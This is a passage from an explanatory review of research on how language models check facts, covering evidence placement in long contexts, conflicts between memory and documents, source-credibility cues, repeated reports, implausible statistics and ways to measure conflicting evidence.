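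Ordinary training on fact-checking examples made a model much more likely to keep its verdict after evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims paired with their evidence, which raised its accuracy on FEVER to 96%. After the first removal of evidence, it still gave the original verdict on 86% of the claims. Every training example had contained enough evidence for a verdict, so none had taught the model to abstain. When the researchers added a second copy of each example, with the evidence removed and "not enough evidence" as the correct answer, accuracy stayed at 96% and the share of unchanged verdicts fell to about 1%. But on one of the other datasets, which contained claims about the climate, accuracy with all the evidence present was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

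All of these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Finding the evidence in a longer text

Giving a model evidence can also do little good. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models (two versions of Llama 3.1, two of Qwen3 and one of Qwen 2.5) to label claims "supported" or "refuted", first with no evidence and then with exactly the right sentences.

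The models judged 61% to 64% of claims correctly from memory alone on FEVEROUS, a set based on Wikipedia text and tables, where guessing would score 50%. They scored 72% to 83% on Climate-FEVER, but the published recall figures imply that about seven in ten of those claims have the same label, so giving that label to every claim would score about 70%.

Giving the five models the right sentences raised their accuracy on FEVEROUS to between 76% and 82%. On HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose only from 53–64% to 61–65%, and Qwen3-32B, the best of the five, gained one point. Even with the right sentences, the models mislabeled more than a third of HOVER claims, so missing information can't have been the main obstacle. They apparently failed to connect the facts or to match them to the claim.

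Bernardelle and colleagues then hid the evidence in filler from the Wikipedia article about llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and put the evidence at 11 positions from beginning to end. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near either end, and it tended to fall as the text grew longer.

A model can become much less accurate when the evidence is surrounded by other text. Qwen 2.5 7B judged 62% of FEVEROUS claims correctly with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 52%, which is lower than with no evidence and barely better than guessing.

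Both Qwen3 models were exceptions, doing worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovering at 8,000. On FEVEROUS, Qwen3-32B did better with the evidence than without it, wherever the evidence was placed. But on HOVER and Climate-FEVER, it scored lower when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the filler than when it answered from memory.

A real search returns pages on the same subject as the claim, so an article about llamas is an odd distraction. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) came closer to normal use and included two newer commercial models. Its test, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims in Japanese, taken from answers that 11 older chatbots gave to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators checked each claim against web pages from a list of accountable sources and recorded the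 passage that decided it.

Niwa and colleagues tested six models on the 1,738 claims that had a usable verdict, varying what they supplied. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Page with the passage | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
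| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When the models are given no evidence, their scores understate what they know. For about a third of the claims, the reference verdict is "not enough information", which only means that the annotators could not settle the claim from the pages they had. A model that knew the answer and gave it would be marked wrong.

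When given the deciding passage, all six models scored within 0.08 of each other. Nearly all of them scored lower when they had to find the passage within a page. Having to choose between pages lowered the four open models' scores further, but barely affected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Llama-3.1-Swallow did little better with ten extracts than with no evidence. Good recent models therefore have less difficulty picking out the right source, at least when a search has already gathered a few short candidates. But even with the deciding passage, the best scores were only 0.75 to 0.77, so the models still misjudged many claims.

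### Claims that answer the question

One of the questions in JSFactCheckBench is whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. A chatbot wrongly replied that there was normally a fee, but correctly added that the number to call was 119. Niwa and colleagues call a claim "main" if it answers the question directly and "sub" if it adds related information. About a quarter of the claims are main and two-thirds are sub, so an overall score mostly reflects the sub claims.

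All six models were less accurate on the main claims than on the supplementary ones. With the full page, GPT-5.1 was right on 71% of the main claims and 75% of the supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but a wider gap, at 67% and 77%. The gap was statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 5 and two of the open models, but could be due to chance for the other three, including GPT-5.1.

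The mix of verdicts is nearly the same for both kinds of claim, so it can't explain the difference. The choice of questions may explain it. They cover points on which people had been spreading misleading information, so a direct answer has to deal with the disputed detail, while the supplementary claims are more often background that many texts repeat. Niwa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

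In some tests, the models received the question and the chatbot's whole answer along with the claim, and were told to judge only that claim. The open models labelled almost everything "supported". LLM-jp-4 gave that verdict to 54% of the claims when it had the deciding passage without the chatbot's answer, and to 93% when it had both. Its macro F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.37. It seems to have treated the answer it was supposed to check as evidence. The commercial models were mostly unaffected, with macro F1 falling by 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.06 for GPT-5.1.

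### From a verdict to a whole check

These tests give the model a prepared claim and usually the evidence. Lin and colleagues built FactArena to cover more of the process. A model first splits a complex claim into parts. It then receives the title and short extract of the top Google result, summarises the useful evidence, and writes a verdict with a justification. The 400 claims came from HOVER and FEVEROUS, and the 16 models were from 2025 or earlier.

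Four of the models also judged the other models' work, but never their own. They compared two models' output at each stage and picked the better one. The ranking came from about 13,000 comparisons and was calculated much like chess ratings.

The models' overall ranking did not match the accuracy of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 66.5%, but came fourth. OpenAI's o3 came first with an accuracy of 65.0%. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 60.9% of claims and finished twelfth, while DeepSeek-R1 was right on 55.1% and finished second.

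Lin and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy is an incomplete measure of fact-checking ability. They are right, since a model can reach a correct label through a poor search or a muddled argument. But the ranking is also flawed, because the judges seem to have given a lot of credit for thorough, well-written work. Their criteria included helpfulness and readability, and DeepSeek-R1 came second even though nearly half of its verdicts were wrong. In a check on 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human experts 75% of the time. The low accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how a chatbot with proper web access would perform, because each model saw an extract from only one search result.

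### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

The documents have been right in the cases so far, but documents can also be wrong, and a checker that always follows them will repeat their errors. A checker that always relies on the model's memory will miss anything that has changed since the model was trained. Almost half of the questions in JSFactCheckBench, for example, have answers that can change over time.

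Researchers call a contradiction between a model's own knowledge and the text it is given a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) explains that two documents can also conflict with each other, and that a model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes when a question is reworded.

Early experiments seemed to conflict on whether models follow their memory or a document that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their remembered answer in 47% of cases, with a 2024 study in which they followed the document in 96%. The 2021 researchers had swapped one name for another in a passage, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, although the two studies also used models of different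 generations.

Newer models can also have this problem. The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 answered questions that called for its own knowledge. It normally got 89.2% right, but only 33.7% when it also saw a plausible text that contradicted what it had learned.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tried the same thing with implausible medical evidence. They started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with the clinical trial reports needed to answer it. They then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. They left the rest of the reports unchanged, including the results.

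Nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. When they were given the reports, their answers for any substitute were much the same as for the real treatments.

The models rarely raised objections in their written reasoning. For the dangerous substances, up to 80% of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One suggested that a "SIM card" in a surgical trial might be a "flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material".

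To see how this happens, Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using one model's internal representation of each word. The model was Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier labelled "toaster" an object at first, but consistently labelled it a treatment after about six mentions in the altered trial reports. Scattering the word through random sentences from trials did not have this effect, so a medical context alone was not enough.

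Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered evidence than for the real evidence. In a smaller test with two models, the outcome changed little when the researchers added warnings from a separate program that flagged implausible evidence, or when they showed the model the answer it had given from memory.

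It is less clear what the models should have done. Following the evidence is reasonable when the treatment has a made-up name, since a real new drug would also have an unfamiliar name. An unrelated medical treatment is a harder case, because doctors sometimes discover that an old drug works for another disease, and a checker that relied on memory would reject the discovery. Only the objects and the poisons are plainly absurd. Even there, one could defend a model's answer as a correct report of the trials, because the question was about what the studies showed. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to the documents they receive, but say the limits of this are unclear. They object more strongly that the models gave these answers confidently and without a warning. A careful reviewer could report what the trials found and add that heroin is not a plausible treatment.

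Some researchers want models to rely more on the documents they are given. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026) changed the initial training so that models would memorise fewer facts about particular people, places and things. The resulting models were better than comparable ones at verifying claims from supplied evidence, with relative gains of up to 20–25% when the evidence was imperfect. Such a model is less likely to rely on an outdated fact, but it would also have less knowledge to help it recognise a false document.

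## What makes a model trust one source more than another?

A search on a disputed question often returns pages that contradict each other, and the model has to choose which to follow. In an early study of this choice, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with paragraphs from real web pages that answered yes or no. A model saw one paragraph for each answer and had to choose an answer using only those two paragraphs. The researchers repeated this with different pairs and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model chose the answer it supported.

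The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs and ran the contests again. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding one line at the top stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The five models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important, such as references. Ignoring references may be sensible for a model without search, since it can't look them up. The effect of the extra line is harder to defend, because the line contained no evidence.

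The experiment left out each page's web address and date, so it could not show whether a model would trust a health agency over a blog. Later researchers restored this information and tested other source cues, such as a source's past accuracy and whether its figures are possible. Source cues are features of a source or report that help determine how much to believe it. Newer models respond to them, sometimes very strongly. But different models respond to different cues, and a model can often identify a cue correctly without using it to reach a verdict.

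### Who made the claim

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 on invented facts. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, company or building, which gave different values for one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to give each answer, then attached a source to each table and measured how those likelihoods changed. The sources were also invented, so none had a reputation the models could have learned.

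Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked highest overall. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The age or sex of a named person had only a weak effect.

Preferring institutions is reasonable when nothing else is known, but Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context. For example, an agency may have been captured by the industry it regulates, or a witness may know more than a newspaper's reporters.

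They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown in their behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. Wan and colleagues also found that their models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with. A user who asks a chatbot which sources it trusts may therefore get a misleading answer.

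A real source's reputation can affect how much a model trusts it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models, especially large ones, strongly prefer particular named sources. Different models tend to share these preferences, but a model may rank the same sources differently in another context.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured how often such preferences lead models to worse choices. Twelve models searched for products, hotels or academic papers that met a list of requirements. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavoured site. Hiding the site's identity weakened the preference, and relabelling an item with a favoured site's name made the models more likely to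 choose it. These were search tasks, but a fact-checker with the same habit would sometimes pick weaker evidence because of where it appeared.

### Swapping two sources' records

A source's past accuracy says more about its reliability than its name does. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use it. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and put them to 13 models. One scenario is about where a reference binder is stored, and the test works like this:

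1. Two observers disagree. The first reports that the binder is in the upper cabinet, and the second reports that it is in the lower one.
2. The model also sees how each observer has done before. Later checks confirmed seven of the first observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the second observer's eight.
3. The model chooses the location that the evidence supports better.
4. In a separate request, the researchers exchange the two records and change nothing else. The second observer now has the better record.
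5. They compare how often the model chooses the second observer's answer in the two versions, across all the scenarios.

The history-swap effect is the difference between these two shares:

effect = share choosing the second observer's answer after the swap − share choosing it before

The effect is 100 percentage points if the model always chooses the observer with the better record, and 0 if it ignores the records. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record, to check whether it had recognised the cue.

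Taken at face value, the observers' records give a 7/8 × 4/8 chance that the first observer is right and the second wrong, and a 1/8 × 4/8 chance of the reverse, so the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the first observer. Eight reports are a small sample, so the true odds are less certain, but the better record is still a reason to prefer the first observer's report.

The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The three middle columns show how much each model's choices changed, in percentage points. Independence is explained below.

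| Model | Named the better source | History swap | Independence, varied with other cues | Independence, varied alone | Accuracy after a trusted check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | – | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 100% |
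| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 100% |

All seven models could nearly always name the observer with the better record, but they differed widely in how much the records affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice in every scenario when the observers' records were swapped. Qwen3.8-27B named the observer with the better record 99.5% of the time but never changed its choice.

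Recognition was also less reliable than it appears from the 99.5%. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified two observers' records as equal in only 0.3% of cases when both had seven correct reports, and in 3% when both had four. GPT-6 Sol recognised equal records 99% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 4% of the time when both records were good. Some models may therefore be choosing the observer who seems likely to be more reliable without really comparing the two records.

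A large swap effect does not mean that a model is accurate. Each model made 10,000 final choices across the 500 scenarios, and 9,000 of those choices have no single correct answer. The observers' reports describe the situation at 12:00, while the question is about 14:00, and nobody has checked what happened in between. The better observer has also been wrong before. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how a choice changes and do not mark it right or wrong.

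For the other 1,000 choices, they added a decisive, trusted check made at 14:00. The seven models in the table then answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time, so their very different treatment of sources hardly mattered. A benchmark that always includes such evidence could give GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B the same score, even though they would behave quite differently on a claim that rests on two conflicting witnesses.

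Part of the contrast may come from the settings used to run the models. The researchers switched off intermediate reasoning for the eight models they ran on their own machines, including all the Qwen models, and used the providers' normal settings for the rest. A Qwen model that reasons before answering might make more use of the records.

### Are two reports really two pieces of evidence?

If two newspapers report the same thing, the second adds support only if its evidence is independent, meaning that the two reports rest on separate observations.

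The difference can be large. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each report about it is right 65% of the time. One report in its favour makes the claim 65% likely. Two separate reports raise that to

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78

If the second report copies the first, the figure stays at 65%. A checker who counted five copies as five separate reports would get 96%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of independence by varying whether two messages came from one original observation or two. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by about 70 points, while the observers' records hardly affected them. GPT-6 Sol looks like the opposite, since its choices shifted by 100 points in response to the records and 0.7 in response to independence.

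But GPT-6 Sol can use independence more than the 0.7 suggests. That figure comes from a test that also varied the quality of the evidence and whether the observers both had good records or both had poor ones. The records alone moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, which left very little for independence to change. In a simpler test with two messengers, who passed on either the same observation or separate ones, independence moved its choices by 42 points. So GPT-6 Sol does use independence, but it may ignore it when the sources' records already point clearly one way.

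Newspapers often reprint news agency stories and rewrite press releases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how such copies mislead language models, notes that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. Filtering out the copies is difficult because common software for comparing texts rates independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites of it. A filter based on similarity would therefore tend to discard real confirmation along with the copies.

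The same problem arises in medicine, where one clinical trial can lead to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave such papers too much combined weight, even when they could recognise that they came from the same trial. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a cue and using it, but this study found it with real publications.

The evidence on plain repetition is more mixed. Schuster and colleagues gave their models a table from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media user, then showed the user's table twice. All 13 models now preferred the user's version, although the second copy added no information. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect. When the researchers showed that table once and named both users above it, the models preferred the government's table. The models apparently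 responded to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

Other experiments found a weaker effect of repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give much less weight to an exact repeat than to a new message. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, repeating a report changed most models' choices by less than five points. But Claude Opus 4.7 chose the repeated answer 17 points more often, and GPT-6 Sol chose it 23 points less often, as if repetition made the report less credible.

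The conflicting results may be due to differences in the models and in how the facts were laid out. Schuster's team used older open models, which had to answer immediately, and presented the facts as bare tables. Word-for-word repetition may be a smaller danger with newer models. Repetition is harder to detect in rewritten news stories and in several papers from one trial, because the wording doesn't show their shared origin.

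### Impossible statistics in a convincing report

A report's own numbers can also show that it is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect this. They wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources give different estimates of the same quantity, and the model has to answer with one number. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

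One source, an analyst, sometimes gave only a number as the estimate. In other versions, the analyst added a plausible description of the method, either alone, with valid statistics or with impossible ones. In the rest, the analyst used technical language that did not fit the task. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

The Source Preference Index measures how far the analyst pulls the model away from the other sources:

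index = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose the analyst says that 75% of customers stay, while the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 66%, the index is (66 − 46)/(75 − 46), or about 0.69. The index is 0 if the model gives the others' average and 1 if it gives the analyst's figure.

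In the retention thread, the analyst claims to have studied 2,400 accounts and found that 75% stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could be off because of the luck of the sample. For a share p in a sample of n, the usual formula for the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the square root is about 0.0088, so the interval runs from about 73.3% to 76.7%. It is 3.5 percentage points wide, while the analyst's is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times narrower. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about eight million accounts.

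When the six models saw the analyst's claim alone and were told to review its statistics, each identified the specific flaw in at least 95% of cases. They questioned the claim much less often when it appeared in a thread with three other sources. The five models that reveal their reasoning raised the problem there in 12% to 29% of cases, and the models often endorsed the analyst anyway. Opus 4.5 called one interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous".

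Describing a plausible method already moved the models most of the way towards the analyst. Adding valid statistics moved them further. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra effect, even though it should have lowered the models' trust in the analyst.

The 74% is an average over three quite different errors. In the advertising thread, the analyst reports a p-value lower than the study's design allows. Even in the review task, no model identified that flaw more than 23% of the time, so most failures on this thread show a lack of knowledge. In the disease thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data, compared with 0.71 in the valid version. Pradhan and Goley argue that such noisy data can't support a correlation above about 0.75, and that the highest published value is about 0.87. That makes 0.97 very hard to believe,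 but anyone who doesn't know about this limit would take the higher correlation as a sign of better analysis.

A separate measure shows how much the threads differ. It is the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate, so 25% would mean equal weight.

| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid statistics | Retention: impossible | Disease: method only | Disease: valid statistics | Disease: impossible |
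|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention thread, the impossible interval gave the analyst no extra influence over Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and almost none over GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley's claim that models give impossible intervals the same weight as valid ones is therefore too strong for these three. However, the three models still trusted the analyst at least as much as if there had been no statistics, while a careful reader would have trusted the analyst less.

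The disease thread is better evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. Five of the models identified the suspicious correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, yet all five gave the analyst more influence when the value was suspicious than when it was valid. GPT-5.4 did the same, but it identified the flaw in only 20% of reviews.

Hints about a source's interests hardly mattered. In some threads, the analyst mentioned having brought the company to the firm, or a colleague remarked that the bank behind one estimate had been promoting a rival. These hints changed the index by 0.02 on average, compared with about 0.45 for a plausible method and valid statistics. Many of the hints were indirect, so a blunter disclosure might have had more effect.

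### Looking inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined what happens inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 as the models read a thread. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which it updates in many steps, called layers, before producing an answer. The researchers used these numbers to train a simple classifier to distinguish two kinds of thread. They trained it on threads about one topic, such as retention, and tested it on threads about another, such as disease. If the classifier still works on the new topic, the model probably represents the difference in a similar way across topics.

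The classifier could tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones across topics, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.52 and 0.56 at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The models apparently had a general signal for whether an analysis sounded appropriate, but not for whether its numbers made sense.

When the models read the analyst's message alone, the second distinction was much easier to detect, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the other sources suppress a signal that the model would otherwise have. But they counted a classifier as successful even if it was consistently wrong, since its answers could then be reversed. Classifiers trained on the disease thread got the other two topics exactly backwards. This suggests that each error has its own signal, rather than all of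 them sharing one for bad statistics.

Some of the information also remained in the full thread. A classifier trained and tested only on the retention thread scored 0.995 for OLMo. The model evidently represented the strange interval, but differently from the other errors.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's wording and restored it one layer at a time to see where it affected the estimate. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical results in Qwen. The wording had a strong effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed. These findings cover only two open models of moderate size, before they begin to reason. Nobody outside the companies that make the Claude models and GPT-5.4 can examine those models in this way.

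### Can instructions and layout change the weighting?

How much a model relies on a source cue depends partly on how the evidence is laid out. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 points depending on whether the later reports appeared in the text before or after an earlier trusted record, even though the event times were the same in both versions. GPT-6 Sol's choices barely changed.

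The researchers then gave three Qwen models extra text, containing no new evidence, just before the final question. The table shows the history-swap effect, in percentage points, on all 500 scenarios.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
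| The same facts arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Arranged facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use the sources' records more, but arranging the facts neatly added little. The largest effect came from the rule, which told the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events, and not to treat repetition as confirmation.

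The smallest model never responded to the records, but the rule increased its sensitivity to independence. In a related test with Qwen3.8-27B, even stating the exact number of correct past reports left the swap effect at zero. Irrelevant text reduced the influence of presentation order by more than half for the two larger models but doubled it for the smallest one.

These results show that an instruction can make a model use information it was neglecting. They do not show that its verdicts improved, because the choices had no correct answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) avoided this problem in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* by inventing worlds in which they could calculate the correct probability exactly. They found that the value of telling a model to count each source once depends on how it behaves without that instruction. A model can also follow the instruction more closely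 without getting closer to the correct probability.

Instructions alone may not stop repetition from changing which sources a model trusts. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of sources and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repeated text, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Additional training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by nearly 80%, while the model kept most of its preference for attributed information.

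Pradhan and Goley are more pessimistic about prompts. They tried three, ranging from a general request to think critically to a checklist of the kinds of error in the threads. They report that none produced "selective discernment" and that every model that lost trust in false statistics also lost trust in valid ones, which they interpret as blanket scepticism.

The paper's own figures don't support this. The table shows the Source Preference Index without an added prompt and with the checklist, calculated from the changes the paper reports.

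| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap without checklist | Gap with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

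The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the desired result, with trust falling by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also became more discerning, but their trust in valid statistics fell considerably. Haiku 4.5 trusted valid statistics more and impossible ones very slightly less, a pattern that Pradhan and Goley say no model achieved. Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 came to trust both kinds more, so their wider gap does not reflect greater scepticism.

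The checklist is still not a practical remedy, because whoever writes it has to know what kinds of error to expect. A simpler instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent clearly helped only Opus 4.5 separate good figures from bad ones. Its trust fell by 0.24 for the impossible statistics and by 0.05 for the valid ones. The other five models' trust fell by about the same amount for both.

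## What does a model conclude when the evidence itself is divided?

Choosing the more reliable source is only one way to deal with documents that contradict each other. Suppose a checker has two reports on the councillor's bus lane, and one seems to say that accidents fell while the other seems to deny it. There are four possibilities:

- **The conflict is only apparent.** One report covers 2023 and the other 2025, or one counts all accidents and the other only those involving cyclists. Both can be right, and the answer should say what each figure refers to.
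- **Better evidence settles it.** The police record shows a fall, while a shopkeeper remembers more crashes than before. The answer should be that accidents fell.
- **The conflict stays open.** Two equally careful studies compare the road with different sets of similar roads and reach opposite results. The right verdict is "conflicting evidence".
- **There is too little evidence.** On a closer reading, both reports measure how fast cars drive, not how often they crash. The right verdict is "not enough evidence".

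A model can make two opposite errors when judging whether a question is open. It can show false certainty by stating one side as settled when the question is open, or false balance by saying "experts disagree" when the evidence settles it. Reducing one error can easily increase the other, and a test that measures only one of them will give a high score to a model that always commits or always hedges.

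### ConflictScore and false certainty

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of false certainty. A language model splits an answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels every document separately as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Many earlier measures treat the documents as one body of text and accept a claim if any of them supports it, so they miss disagreement between documents.

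The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second is the average over all claims of this ratio:

ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

For example, when asked in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, the search chatbot Perplexity replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, two documents support that claim and two contradict it by describing exceptions, so the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. An answer that recommends vaccination but names the exceptions has a ratio of 0, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.

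Models are good at detecting conflicts when they compare a claim with one document at a time. On 2,293 test items from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 90% of the conflicts and 98% of the items without a conflict. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the model's errors and attributed 28 to faulty dataset labels.

They then tested whether models acknowledge conflicts in their own writing. Three models received conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics from the collection by Wan and colleagues and wrote a three-paragraph report on each topic. One version of the instructions did not mention disagreement, another briefly asked the model to hedge, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing statements. The table shows the share of claims in conflict.

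| Model | No hedging instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The instructions made almost no difference, although the method may have hidden some improvement. It splits sentences into separate claims, so a balanced sentence such as "one agency reports a fall and another reports a rise" becomes two claims that each take a side. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the detailed rules did no better than the brief ones.

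The reports also seem to have sided mostly with the majority of the pages. The second score was between 0.14 and 0.19, so when a claim was in conflict, on average no more than about a third of the relevant pages contradicted it.

ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so it can't detect false balance. For example, a claim that nine health agencies support and one conspiracy website denies counts as conflicted on the first score, and a model could improve its result by hedging about the claim.

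Telling a model about conflicts can still help it find the right answer. Liu and colleagues used a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with search results alone, 86.8% with an added instruction to attend to the evidence, and 89.0% when it was told which of its claims were in conflict and answered again. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.5 points over search results alone. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt.

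The feedback sometimes made an answer worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but switched to the false claim that chewing it is illegal because that claim appeared in several of the documents.

### Conflicts that better evidence should settle

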